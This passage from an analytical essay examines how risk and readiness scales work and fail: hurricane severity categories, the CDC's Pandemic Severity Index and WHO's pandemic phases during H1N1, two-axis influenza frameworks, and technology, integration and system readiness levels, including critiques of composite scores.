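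One of those two storms may not have been a fair test. Participants read that "Hurricane Tau" would bring 120-mile-per-hour winds, which are category 3, and 8 feet of surge, which the warning rated category 2. But 8 feet is category 3 by the limits in Bloemendaal's thesis, and the tie between surge and wind would raise Tau to category 4 overall. People using the new scale saw a lower rating than its published rules would give, which may explain some of their reluctance to leave.

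The drop doesn't seem to come from Tau alone. When Mol and colleagues sorted all the storms by their category on the new scale, they found lower evacuation intent for category 3 and below and higher intent for categories 5 and 6. People using the new scale responded more strongly to surge and rain and less strongly to wind. This might be what a good scale should do, since it would get people to leave for the worst storms without evacuating whole towns for mild ones. But many people treat category 3 as the point at which to leave, and the scale would do harm if it led them to stay home for a category 3 storm with 8 feet of surge. Mol and colleagues say the lower intent at category 3 needs more study.

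The sandbag result is inconclusive. Mol and colleagues had committed to count a difference as real only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.5 percent of the time, and the figure was 0.9 percent. The result would have passed the 5 percent limit that many studies use. In a separate analysis of all ten storms, each extra category of rain raised sandbag use by about two percentage points more under the new scale than under Saffir-Simpson. That effect met the study's standard but is small.

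Mol and colleagues conclude that people make "better informed and more appropriate decisions" with the new scale. The claim that decisions are better informed is well supported, but the claim that they are more appropriate is harder to accept, given the evacuation results and the fact that four of the five authors had helped design the scale. The advance plan limits how much their involvement could have affected the analysis, and they reported the results that went against them. Still, they chose the storms and the questions, and nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the test. The test also measured what people said they would do about imaginary storms, and they may act differently in a real one, when they have to pack and make arrangements with their employer.

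More basically, the experiment doesn't test the overall number on its own. Participants using the new scale saw three hazard ratings beside it, while those using Saffir-Simpson saw none for surge or rain. The separate ratings almost certainly explain why the new scale helped people identify the main hazard, because the answer was usually the hazard with the highest rating, and an overall 5 doesn't show which hazard that is. This benefit, the largest in the study, is therefore evidence for rating hazards separately, which is close to what the Center already favors. Mol and colleagues also cite focus groups in which many participants liked the new scale for its separate ratings.

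The evacuation results may have come from people seeing an overall category of 5 instead of 3, as Collins would expect, or the 5 for rain may have been enough on its own. A third group that saw the hazard ratings without an overall category would have helped to settle this. Bloemendaal and colleagues called for research on single and separate categories in 2021, but four years later the main experiment on their scale still didn't compare the two.

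### A category 6 for wind alone

A different, better-known proposal for a category 6 is easy to confuse with this one. Wehner and Kossin (2024), in *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale*, point out that category 5 has no upper limit, so a storm with winds of 160 miles per hour gets the same number as one with winds of 200. They consider a sixth category for winds above 192 miles per hour. According to Berkeley Lab, where Wehner works, they based that threshold on how the ranges widen from one category to the next. Five storms worldwide between 1980 and 2021 would have qualified, all in the last nine years of the record. In their simulations, two degrees Celsius of warming doubles the risk of such storms in the Gulf of Mexico.

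Adding a sixth category would make the scale longer without making it measure anything new. Katrina would still be a category 3 and Ike a category 2. Wilma, which is a 6 on the severity scale because of its water, would remain a 4. Kossin told Berkeley Lab that a sixth category wouldn't solve the problem of flooding and surge. He said the paper was meant to draw attention to the growing danger from wind, not to propose a change to the scale. Collins sees no need for a category 6 on a scale that covers only wind.

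Critics doubt that a Category 6 would help even with wind. Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, in Gizmodo's *Do We Really Need a Category 6 for Hurricanes?*, notes that no Atlantic hurricane on record would have qualified, since the strongest, Allen in 1980, reached 190 miles per hour. Robert Simpson, who helped create the original scale, argued that winds above 155 miles per hour would seriously damage any building, however well engineered, so a higher category would add nothing. *Cat 6 hurricanes have arrived*, a commentary supporting Wehner and Kossin, replies that this may have been true once, but builders in places such as southern Florida now make stronger structures.

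A new top category could also make the ones below it seem safer. Good Morning America reports that some experts fear people would not evacuate for a category 4 or 5 hurricane because it was no longer the worst. Mol and colleagues found a drop in evacuation intent at category 3 and below, which is consistent with this worry, but their scale differed from Saffir-Simpson in too many other ways to clearly attribute the drop to the sixth category.

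The Center has shown no interest in either version. Its director, Michael Brennan, said in ArcaMax's *You're gonna need a bigger number* that it had no plans for a category 6, mainly because it was already trying "to not emphasize the scale very much". Daniel Brown, who oversees its hurricane forecasters, told Gizmodo that nobody at NOAA was working to modify the scale. The Center's list of changes for the 2026 season, published in March, includes no combined scale or new category. It does include the surge warnings for Hawaii and a new graphic of the peak surge forecast along each stretch of the islands' coast.

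## Pandemic scales that measured deaths or spread, but not both

In February 2007 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) introduced the Pandemic Severity Index, which would sort future influenza pandemics into five categories by how often the disease killed. The CDC's director, Julie Gerberding, said the planners meant it to mimic the hurricane scale, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS ties pandemic mitigation advice to severity* (2007). Hurricane Katrina had made the idea of severity levels familiar to the public.

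The World Health Organization (WHO) already had a different scale, with six phases that tracked how far a new influenza virus had spread. Governments had tied decisions to both scales by April 2009, when a new H1N1 virus appeared in Mexico and the United States.

### School closures by category

The Pandemic Severity Index, introduced in *Interim Pre-pandemic Planning Guidance* (2007), used the case fatality ratio, the share of people who fall ill with a disease who die of it. The table combines the index's five bands with the measures in the guidance.

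| Category | Case fatality ratio | US deaths if 30% fall ill | Schools and childcare | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.1% | under 90,000 | No general closure | Sick people stay home |
| 2 | 0.1–0.5% | 90,000–450,000 | Consider closing for up to 4 weeks | Sick people stay home; consider home quarantine for their households and fewer contacts among adults |
| 3 | 0.5–1% | 450,000–900,000 | As for category 2 | As for category 2 |
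| 4 | 1–2% | 900,000–1.8 million | Plan to close for up to 12 weeks | All of the above |
| 5 | 2% or more | 1.8 million or more | As for category 4 | As for category 4 |

The death figures assume that 30 percent of about 300 million Americans fall ill and that nobody does anything to slow the disease. California Healthline's *Flu Outbreak Plans Draw on Warning Model Used for Hurricanes* (2007) gives 1.8 million deaths for category 5, which is 2 percent of those 90 million people. CDC officials put the 1918 pandemic in category 5 and those of 1957 and 1968 in category 2.

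The five categories led to only three different responses. The largest change came at a case fatality ratio of 1 percent, where school closures went from a local option for a few weeks to a recommendation for up to three months. The CDC wanted to save long closures for severe pandemics because parents would miss work and lose income, and some children would lose their school meals. The category determined what communities should do, but they were to start only once laboratories had confirmed a cluster of cases in their state or region and the virus was passing between households.

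The CDC knew that one ratio couldn't describe a whole pandemic. It listed other important factors, such as how many people would fall ill, which age groups would suffer most and how many others each patient would infect. But it doubted that anyone would know these early on, whereas the first clusters of cases might show the fatality ratio. It also argued that this ratio affects the death toll more than the illness rate does. Doubling either one doubles the deaths, but the fatality ratio varies much more between outbreaks. *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2013) built a later scale using US records in which the share of people falling ill runs from under 10 percent to over 25, while the fatality ratio runs from under 0.02 percent to over 1. The fatality ratio is therefore a good choice for anyone limited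 to one number for predicting deaths, provided they can measure it.

### A ratio that nobody could measure in time

The early ratio of deaths to cases can be wrong in either direction. People may die weeks after they fall ill, so an early count misses later deaths, which makes the ratio too low. But many people with mild influenza never see a doctor or take a test, so the count also misses cases, which makes the ratio too high. Reed and colleagues at the CDC think the missing cases matter more for influenza. In the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic, confirmed US cases gave a ratio of 0.3 percent, about ten times the later estimate. The early figure falls in category 2 of the index and the later one in category 1.

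Counts from different countries were even less consistent. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), a review committee's report on the response, includes a map of confirmed cases on May 18, 2009. Mexico had 3,103 cases and 68 deaths, and the United States had 5,123 cases and 5 deaths. Dividing deaths by cases gives 2.2 percent for Mexico, which is category 5, and just under 0.1 percent for the United States, which is category 1. The ratio was available early, as the CDC had hoped, but it wasn't reliable. Although Mexico's patients may also have fared worse for other reasons, the virus was the same, and a planner in a third country would have had to choose between closing schools for twelve weeks and not closing them at all.

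Even a perfectly measured case fatality ratio doesn't show how many people will catch the disease, and the index simply assumed a 30 percent illness rate every time. A pandemic that kills 0.4 percent of the people who fall ill is a category 2, and one that kills 0.6 percent is a category 3. But if the first makes 30 percent of Americans ill and the second only 10 percent, the first kills 360,000 people and the second 180,000. The same kind of error ranked Hurricane Charley above Hurricane Ike. A disease that spreads widely can also fill hospitals and empty workplaces without killing many people, and a scale of deadliness doesn't measure that.

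### How a mostly mild virus reached phase 6

WHO's pandemic phases, by contrast, measured spread but not deaths. WHO posted its latest version of the phases on April 25, 2009, the day its emergency committee first met about H1N1. A virus reached phase 5 when it was spreading between people in at least two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6, a pandemic, when it also caused sustained community outbreaks in a second region. H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections, but it stayed at phase 3 because it rarely passed from one person to another. H1N1 killed roughly one in 5,000 of the Americans who fell ill, and it reached phase 6 within seven weeks of the committee's first meeting.

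WHO raised the phase to 4 on April 27 and to 5 on April 29, then waited six weeks before declaring phase 6. According to CIDRAP News' *WHO declares pandemic of novel H1N1 virus* (2009), WHO feared that phase 6 would set off trade embargoes, travel restrictions and a rush of worried but healthy people to hospitals. Some countries had already overreacted. Several had banned pork from North America, although WHO said pork was safe, and one had ordered the slaughter of all its pigs.

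On June 11, with 28,774 confirmed cases in 74 countries, WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared phase 6 and said the pandemic appeared to be of "moderate severity". When reporters asked what "moderate" meant, Keiji Fukuda, an assistant director-general, said that most cases were mild, that some younger people had become seriously ill or died, and that health systems were under stress but coping. WHO's guidance had promised an early rating of mild, intermediate or severe. "Moderate" was not one of those ratings, and WHO did not formally define it.

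### What the phases set in motion

WHO had examined 119 national plans and found that 68 percent followed the phases in its 2005 guidance, while only about half the countries had chosen triggers of their own. Under the CDC's plan, the agency's director was to assign a category only after WHO had declared phase 6 and the US government had reached one of the later stages on its own list. For the most severe pandemics, US communities were supposed to go on alert at phase 5 and move to standby at phase 6.

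Other countries didn't wait for WHO. Britain had its plan running by about April 27, when it confirmed its first cases, in Scotland. That was two days before phase 5 and more than six weeks before phase 6. Some countries with no cases, however, began to act because the global phase had risen. Countries the virus reached early tended to find WHO's announcements late, while those it reached later found them premature, so a single worldwide phase could hardly have suited both.

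Phase 6 also triggered some vaccine contracts. WHO's review committee confirms that the declaration would activate some manufacturers' advance-purchase agreements, in which governments had reserved vaccine before a pandemic began. *The Public Health Response to 2009 H1N1* says that such agreements required some manufacturers to switch to making pandemic vaccine. A few manufacturers had started work before the declaration, and every manufacturer had received the virus it needed by June 11.

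Some countries ended up with vaccine they couldn't use, while many others had little or none. The trigger was probably part of the reason for the surplus, since it committed governments to buying vaccine without any check on how deadly the virus was. The review committee gives two other reasons. Tests showed that most people needed one dose, not the two that planners had expected, which halved the amount required. Production was also slow, and by the time there was plenty of vaccine, people in some countries had lost interest.

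### WHO's defense and the review committee's verdict

Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, rushing to phase 6 to enrich vaccine makers, and quietly removing severity from its definition of a pandemic. Until May 4, 2009, a page on WHO's website described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO deleted the phrase that day without noting the change.

WHO's main defense was that the phases had never measured severity. Two days before the declaration, Fukuda told reporters that phase 6 would mean that the virus had spread, not that it was making people sicker. He acknowledged that people would expect a higher phase to be more worrying. In 2008, WHO had considered a severity scale, with the US index as an example, but decided against fixing one in advance because severity would differ between countries with different health services, early data would be poor,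 and a numerical scale might suggest more precision than was possible. The counts from Mexico and the United States a year later bore out all three concerns.

The committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, largely sided with WHO. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision and concluded that WHO had delayed phase 6 until sustained spread was undeniable. It also thought critics should judge WHO by what people knew at the time. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died. As late as August, White House science advisers described a scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 US deaths, about five times the later estimates. H1N1 also differed from ordinary influenza in whom it killed. People under 65 accounted for 87 percent of the US deaths, and working-age adults were 12 times as likely to die as in a typical season.

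The committee said WHO could reasonably claim not to have changed its definition of a pandemic, because none of its guidelines had made severity a requirement. This seems generous toward the 1999 version, which said WHO would declare a pandemic once a new virus had caused several outbreaks in one country, had spread to others and looked likely to cause "serious morbidity and mortality" in some part of the population. The last criterion reads a lot like a severity requirement, though H1N1 might well have met it, given how it was affecting young adults in Mexico.

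The committee was more critical of the scale itself. It called the phases needlessly complex, with more stages than there were different responses, and suggested cutting them to three: baseline, alert and pandemic. It also faulted WHO for having no consistent, measurable and understandable way to describe severity. It thought spread alone should still define a pandemic, but that governments needed a separate measure of severity to decide how to respond. It recommended that WHO develop a "basket of indicators", such as hospitalization rates and deaths, and test them on every influenza epidemic so that they would be ready for the next pandemic.

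WHO was right that its phases measured only spread. But most of the national plans it had examined used those phases, and planners had written many of them with H5N1 in mind, a virus that would have caused mass death if it had spread between people. These planners wrongly assumed that any virus reaching phase 6 would be that deadly. When H1N1 arrived, officials from across the Americas found that their planned measures didn't entirely suit the virus.

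### Scoring severity and transmissibility separately

Reed and colleagues proposed scoring a pandemic separately on transmissibility (how easily the virus passes between people) and clinical severity (how sick it makes those who catch it). Combining the old index with WHO's phases would not give the same information, because a phase shows which parts of the world a virus has reached, whereas transmissibility helps predict what share of the people there will fall ill.

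Each axis draws on several measures, so that officials can use whichever are available. Transmissibility runs from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 7, and the score on each axis is the median, or middle value, of its measures. Four measures of transmissibility were available for 2009, and each scored 3:

- About 20 percent of people had symptoms.
- About 13 percent of people living with a patient fell ill too.
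- Each patient infected about 1.4 others.
- Influenza-like illness accounted for 7 percent of outpatient visits at the peak.

On the severity axis, the 2009 pandemic's fatality ratio of 0.02 percent and its ratio of deaths to hospitalizations of 4.7 percent both scored 2. The 2009 pandemic therefore scored 3 for transmissibility and 2 for severity, while the 1918 pandemic is in the top corner of the grid, with high scores for both.

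| Outbreak | Transmissibility (1–5) | Severity (1–7) | Category on the 2007 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 pandemic | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 1957 pandemic | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1968 pandemic | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2009 pandemic | 3 | 2 | 1 (from its later ratio) |
| 2007–08 influenza season | 2 | 3 | Not a pandemic |
| 2006–07 influenza season | 1 | 1 | Not a pandemic |

By these scores, the 2009 pandemic was less severe for the average patient than the ordinary flu season two years earlier, but it spread more easily. Neither of the older scales could have shown both differences.

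For the first weeks, when data are poor, a simpler version rates each measure only as low to moderate or moderate to high, which gives four quadrants. A virus in quadrant A resembles seasonal influenza, one in B spreads more easily, one in C is more severe, and one in D spreads more easily and is more severe. Reed and colleagues suggest that officials respond to B by slowing the spread and preparing for absences from school and work, and to C or D by also giving early treatment to everyone who is ill. The grid describes a pandemic better than the 2007 index did, but it is less of a trigger on its own because it comes with suggestions instead of the index's fixed closure times.

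The simpler version also allows for missed cases. It sets the dividing line for the fatality ratio at 1 percent, ten times the midpoint of the detailed scale, because the first US estimate in 2009 was about ten times too high. That estimate, 0.3 percent, would now correctly count as low to moderate, though Mexico's 2.2 percent would still count as high. The correction is based on a single pandemic, and Reed and colleagues warn that it may need adjusting if care-seeking or testing changes. It would understate the danger of a disease if doctors found nearly every case.

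Using the median prevents one badly biased measure from distorting the score if the others agree, which is useful when early data are unreliable. But it also prevents a single measure that correctly indicates danger from raising the score. If the fatality ratio scored 7 and the other two severity measures scored 2, the median would be 2. On the proposed hurricane severity scale, by contrast, the overall category is never lower than that of the highest-rated hazard.

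Even two scores can hide large differences between groups. In 2009, 26 percent of Americans under 18 had symptoms, but 0.005 percent of those who fell ill died, so they scored 5 for transmissibility and 1 for severity. People over 65 scored 2 and 4, because fewer of them caught the virus but it killed 0.18 percent of those who did. The overall scores of 3 and 2 describe neither group. Reed and colleagues therefore recommend plotting age groups separately once the data allow it.

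The CDC adopted the framework in 2014. *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017), which succeeded the 2007 guidance, explains that illness rates and fatality ratios had been hard to measure early in the 2009 pandemic. Riley, Ben-Nun and colleagues also saw a need for both axes. In *Early Characterization of the Severity and Transmissibility of Pandemic Influenza* (2015), they expected key decisions in the next pandemic to depend on how easily the virus spread as well as how sick it made each person.

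### WHO's three indicators

WHO later introduced its own method, the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment, which adds a third indicator. *Transmissibility of influenza during the 21st-century epidemics*, a study of influenza in Spain, lists the three as transmissibility, severity of illness, and impact on health care and society. The third is useful because the same virus can overwhelm hospitals in one country but not in another.

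*Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework* (Pung and Lee, 2019) describes how Singapore used the method for ordinary influenza epidemics, much as the review committee had advised. Every week, officials collected data from eight government hospitals, 50 clinics and the national laboratory. They set alert levels for each measure of transmissibility and severity at the 70th and 90th percentiles of its values over the previous two years. Impact had only one measure, and they fixed its alert levels in advance.

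Singapore averaged the percentiles of the underlying measures to get one result for transmissibility and one for severity, so a low measure could partly offset a high one. If one measure of severity was at the 95th percentile and another at the 41st, the average would be 68, just below the first alert level. But Singapore kept the two results separate, so low transmissibility couldn't cancel out high severity. Because the percentiles are based on recent years, the results can show that an epidemic is unusual for Singapore, but not how close it comes to the 1918 pandemic.

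### COVID-19 and the case for a new scale

The two-axis framework was still the official US tool when COVID-19 arrived. In April 2020 three researchers in Brazil, Ribas Freitas, Napimoga and Donalisio, applied it to Chinese data from before mid-February. They scored the new disease at 5 for transmissibility and between 4 and 7 for severity, which ranked it as the worst pandemic since 1918. The severity range was wide because the fatality ratio was uncertain. A ratio that scores 4 may be as low as 0.1 percent, and one that scores 7 is above 1 percent. On the 2007 index, the same range would have run from category 2 to at least category 4, so officials would not have known whether to consider closing schools for four weeks or plan to close them for twelve. The separate transmissibility score at least showed that the disease spread very easily, whatever its exact fatality ratio. But this was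 a preliminary exercise with a tool made for influenza, and it doesn't show that the framework improved any government's decisions.

WHO's formal alarm for COVID-19 was a public health emergency of international concern, the same declaration it had made for H1N1 on April 25, 2009. When WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, this was a yes-or-no decision. In *The When is Less Important than the What*, a note published that August by the Center for Global Development, Fan, Cash, Bertozzi and Pate argue that a yes-or-no alarm leaves people to either ignore an outbreak or panic about it. The criteria for declaring an emergency are also subjective, and countries have a reason not to report outbreaks because others may respond by restricting travel and trade.

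One proposal is for WHO to build a scale with several levels, each of which could trigger a matching response from local, national and international bodies, as well as the release of international funds for fighting epidemics. Governments and lenders could then agree before an outbreak how much money each level would release. Some vaccine contracts already depend on WHO's emergency declaration, so a scale with more levels might let buyers commit to smaller orders at first.

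Fan and colleagues cite hurricane categories and the Richter scale for earthquakes as proof that objective measurements can communicate risk well, but these examples are weaker evidence than they look. Hurricane categories are based on wind speed, which is objective, yet for decades they gave bad estimates of storm surge. Forecasters can also measure a hurricane's wind from an aircraft before the storm reaches land, whereas the early fatality ratio of a new disease depends on who gets tested. If money depended on an outbreak's level on the scale, a country might also have a reason to exaggerate the outbreak, which could offset its present reason to hide it.

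The proposal doesn't yet define where one level ends and the next begins, or how to combine the measurements. It lists three factors that the scale should include: whether the disease spreads through the air or by droplets, whether people without symptoms can pass it on, and how much remains uncertain. None of these measures how often the disease kills. H1N1 was a new respiratory virus, and little was known about it in April 2009, so the scale might rate it much as WHO's phases did unless the designers add a measure of deadliness.

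## Technology readiness levels and the parts that did not fit together

A pandemic scale that releases money level by level is still only a proposal, but the US Defense Department has long made spending depend on technology readiness levels. This nine-level scale describes how thoroughly developers have shown that a new technology works. NASA devised the levels in the 1970s because its researchers and mission planners often disagreed about what counted as proof. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) traces the scale's growth from seven published levels in 1989 to nine in 1995, and its spread from spacecraft to oil wells and consumer electronics.

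| Level | What developers have shown | When the Defense Department expects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has observed the basic principles | |
| 2 | Someone has worked out a possible use | |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments support the critical function | |
| 4 | A component works in the laboratory | Before technology development (milestone A) |
| 5 | A component works in a relevant environment | |
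| 6 | A prototype or model of the system or subsystem works in a relevant environment | Before full development (milestone B) |
| 7 | A prototype works in the environment where people will use it | Before production (milestone C) |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | |
| 9 | The finished system has worked on real missions | |

The Defense Department adopted the scale after a 1999 report, *Best Practices*, from GAO, the office that audits federal spending for Congress. GAO had studied leading commercial firms and concluded that they got better results partly because they finished developing a technology before putting it into a product. It advised the department to use readiness levels everywhere and to require level 7 before committing to a program. From 2001 the department required new programs to use the levels, but it set the minimum for full development at level 6.

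### The level 6 gate

The level 6 rule controls investment rather than warning of a hazard. It holds a program back while its readiness level is low, whereas a surge warning prompts action when the forecast is high. A wrong readiness level usually leads to delay and overspending, not deaths. A contractor wants a high readiness level, while an AI company facing a capability threshold would prefer a low score.

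Officials have always had ways around the readiness requirement. When a technology falls short, the official in charge of the milestone can waive the requirement after reviewing the program's plan for managing the risk. The oil company BP, which uses the same scale, requires 15 people to sign such a waiver.

Congress once backed the gate with a stricter law. Under the US Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2010), a major program could not enter full development until the official in charge had certified several things, including that the technology had been "demonstrated in a relevant environment", which is close to the wording of level 6. An official could waive this for critical national security reasons, but every later budget request had to state prominently that the program hadn't met the requirements.

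In December 2024 Congress removed the certification, the waiver and the budget notice. According to PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, which reproduces the current statute, the official must now confirm only that the demonstration was among the factors "considered". This seems to turn a trigger into a supplementary indicator, because the official could find the technology unproven and still approve the program. Some members of Congress still want firm gates. A 2026 House defense bill, listed on the legislation site Bill Sponsor, has a section that would limit construction of a battleship until its technology readiness levels are certified.

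### What a level leaves out

Assessors usually rate each component separately, so the levels may not show whether the components work together. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter partly because two technologies that engineers had evaluated independently used different units, one metric and one English. A BP manager with 18 years in the industry told Olechowski and colleagues that many of the industry's big mistakes came from managing the connections between components poorly.

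In principle, the upper levels should catch this, since they call for tests of a system or subsystem. Under NASA's handbook, a component keeps level 9 only if an identical unit has already worked in the same configuration and environment. If the configuration is different, the component drops to level 5, even if it has flown many times. But people don't apply this rule consistently. NASA staff told Olechowski and colleagues in interviews that the agency was still considering whether replacing one part of a proven vehicle should lower the whole vehicle's level.

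A readiness level also doesn't show whether a factory can make the technology in quantity. The first airplanes flew, but their builders made them one at a time with bicycle equipment.

A technology readiness level also does not show how hard the next level will be to reach. *Contextual Role of TRLs and MRLs in Technology Management* (Fernandez, 2010), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, includes a table of typical costs in which reaching level 4 usually costs several times as much as reaching level 3. Level 8 is typically the most expensive step, and level 9 usually costs less. Two technologies at level 5 may need very different amounts of money and time to reach level 6.

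BP had this problem with a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency. Its new outlet valves were at level 3 because nobody had tested them under the sea. BP used a "weakest link" rule, in which a system gets the level of its least developed component, so the whole device also counted as level 3. A manager recalled that this alarmed the company's leadership, although engineers could have raised the valves to level 5 quickly by testing them in a pressure chamber.

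### What practitioners ranked highest

To find out which omissions matter most in practice, Olechowski and colleagues first interviewed employees at seven organizations: NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google. They sorted complaints from 19 employees, along with evidence from company documents, into 15 problems. For *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*, Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016) then asked a larger group to rank the problems.

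The survey went to about 5,370 members of INCOSE, an international society of systems engineers, and was also posted in online groups. Of 190 responses, 167 were usable and 113 included the full ranking exercise. Each of these 113 people saw 15 sets of five problems and picked the most and least critical in each set, which prevented them from rating everything as important. The table shows nine of the 15 problems.

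| Problem | Times chosen as most critical | Times chosen as least critical | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on making components work together | 237 | 30 | +207 |
| No rating for the connections between components | 193 | 27 | +166 |
| Unclear what happens when a part or the environment changes | 188 | 41 | +147 |
| No level for the system as a whole | 135 | 35 | +100 |
| Unknown likelihood of reaching the next level | 120 | 80 | +40 |
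| Unknown effort to reach the next level | 130 | 101 | +29 |
| Assessments depend on who makes them | 123 | 106 | +17 |
| No clear basis for granting waivers | 60 | 151 | −91 |
| No good way to display the results | 32 | 334 | −302 |

The top four problems all concern how components form a system, and they ranked highest in every group of respondents that Tomaschek and colleagues compared. Respondents chose the top-ranked problem as most critical 42 percent of the times they saw it, compared with the 20 percent expected from random choices. Opinions on the problems in the middle varied so much that their order means little.

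The sample may have favored this result. Making components work together is a systems engineer's job, so INCOSE members would notice when it goes wrong, and 61 percent of the responses came from aerospace or defense, where products are unusually complex. The finding is believable for such products, since the earlier interviews suggested the same thing. Manufacturing wasn't among the 15 problems, so the survey can't show how it compares.

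### Separate levels for manufacturing and integration

A working group from the Defense Department and industry designed manufacturing readiness levels to be used alongside technology readiness levels, with roughly matching numbers. They run from 1, when someone has identified the basic manufacturing implications, to 10, when a factory is producing at full rate. At level 6, a manufacturer can make a prototype under conditions similar to real production. Fernandez wrote in 2010 that the department had not adopted manufacturing levels department-wide and that they were meeting the same resistance technology levels had met at first.

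Integration readiness levels rate the connection between two components instead of the components themselves. Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009) describe nine levels in *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*. At level 1, engineers have only identified how the two components will connect. At level 3, the components can exchange data that both can interpret, and at level 4 engineers can check that the data received match the data sent. Level 6 includes labeling units of measurement, the step that went wrong with the Mars orbiter. Level 9 again means success on real missions.

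Researchers applied the integration levels to the Mars orbiter, the Ariane 5 rocket and two cases from the Hubble Space Telescope, and reported that low levels would have shown which parts of each project needed attention. This is weak evidence, because they already knew what had gone wrong. Ross (2016), in *Application of System and Integration Readiness Levels to Department of Defense Research*, also objects that the definitions are mostly about information and control. Early motorcycles had fixed foot-pegs, until riders' crashes led makers to switch to folding ones. A scale about exchanging data is little help in rating the connection between a rider and a foot-peg, though that connection can also be badly designed.

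### Combining the levels into one number

A large system has dozens of technologies and even more connections, and managers want to know how the whole project is doing. Sauser and colleagues therefore proposed a composite index, the system readiness level, which runs from 0 to 1. They divide every technology and integration level by 9, then calculate a score for each technology:

Sᵢ = (1/nᵢ) × Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ × Tⱼ)

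Here Tⱼ is technology j's readiness level divided by 9, and Lᵢⱼ is the integration level between technologies i and j, also divided by 9. A technology's connection with itself counts as perfect, so Lᵢᵢ is 1, and two technologies with no planned connection get 0. nᵢ is the number of connections technology i has, including the one with itself. The system's score is the plain average of all the Sᵢ.

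Take two technologies at levels 9 and 6, joined by an integration level of 3. Dividing by 9 gives 1, 0.67 and 0.33.

- The first technology gets 1 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.67 = 1.22, which becomes 0.61 when divided by its two connections.
- The second gets 0.33 × 1 + 1 × 0.67 = 1, which becomes 0.50.
- The average of 0.61 and 0.50 is 0.56.

Sauser and colleagues match scores from 0.40 to 0.59 with technology development, 0.60 to 0.79 with full development, and 0.80 to 0.89 with production. By technology levels alone, this system would pass the level 6 gate. Its score of 0.56 puts it a phase earlier because of the poor connection, which is what the index is for. (The bands came from trying the formula on sample systems, and Sauser and colleagues were still testing them in the field.)

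But very different systems can get the same score:

| Technology levels | Integration level | Score of each technology | System score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 6 | 3 | 0.61 and 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 9 and 3 | 6 | 0.61 and 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 0.56 and 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 9 and 9 | 1 | 0.56 and 0.56 | 0.56 |

The second system includes a technology that is still an early experiment. The last system has two technologies that have worked on real missions, but engineers have barely begun to connect them. The two systems need different work, but a reader can't tell from the score of 0.56 which work is needed. Compensation in the score hides the kind of problem that integration levels were supposed to reveal.

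Sauser and colleagues warn against judging a system by its overall score alone and recommend also looking at each technology's score. This can reveal a technology that lags behind the system. In their example of a Navy system with 20 technologies and an overall score of 0.76, one technology was at level 9 but had two connections at level 5. Its score was 0.58, which put it one phase behind the system. In the table above, however, even the separate scores don't distinguish the first system from the second, or the third from the fourth. A manager would have to check the original levels to tell them apart.

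### Why multiplying levels is doubtful

Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, objects to multiplying and averaging readiness levels because doing so treats the steps between them as equal. Readiness levels are ranks, like finishing places in a race, which don't show how many seconds separated the runners. Level 6 is above level 3 but isn't twice as ready, and moving a sensor from level 5 to 7 may take a very different amount of effort from moving a power system from 5 to 7.

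Suppose NASA had numbered its top technology level 12 instead of 9 and changed nothing else. The levels would still be in the same order. But if Sauser's formula divided technology levels by 12, the two systems would no longer tie at 0.56. The one with technologies at the top level and level 3 would score 0.52, and the one with two technologies at level 6 would score 0.42. The tie depended on how NASA happened to number the levels, so it can't be a fact about the systems.

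Adding a connection can also raise a technology's score above its own readiness level. In one of Kujawski's examples, with three technologies, a technology at level 6 scores 0.59. Connecting it perfectly to another at level 9 raises its score to 0.73, although the technology itself hasn't changed and its readiness level is only 0.67 on the same scale (6 divided by 9).

Kujawski would count how many technologies and connections are at each level, or report the lowest level of each, which would be "6 and 3" in the worked example above. Renumbering the levels in the same order can't change which component is the weakest. Reporting the lowest level also prevents a strong component from hiding a weak one but, as BP found with its valves, the lowest level may be easy to raise. Kujawski acknowledges that neither method estimates what the next phase will cost or how long it will take.

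Sauser replied in an email, which Kujawski showed at a conference, that the index was working well for all of the team's customers. But engineers at John Deere tried to calculate it for a project and gave up because, as one put it, "the math [...] didn't work". A NASA technologist told Olechowski and colleagues that everybody wanted a level for the whole system but nobody had come up with a useful one. Kujawski later complained in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013) that several major defense programs had begun using the index without enough scrutiny.

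Ross tried to repair the index by adding manufacturing levels and capping each technology's score at its own readiness level. This fixes the fault in Kujawski's three-technology example. But Ross still multiplies ranks and averages the results, so a strong technology can offset a weak one.

### Many scales and few requirements

Readiness scales have multiplied as people added new ones to cover what earlier ones left out. In April 2024 the US Army asked a group of experts whether integration levels could speed up its purchases, and the National Academies' *Integration Readiness Levels* (2024) summarizes their workshop. Steven Hirshorn, a chief engineer at NASA, counted 41 readiness and maturity scales in use and guessed that there might be ten times as many. Only the original technology scale is part of NASA policy. The Army doesn't formally use integration levels either, 15 years after Sauser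 and colleagues proposed building them into defense purchasing.

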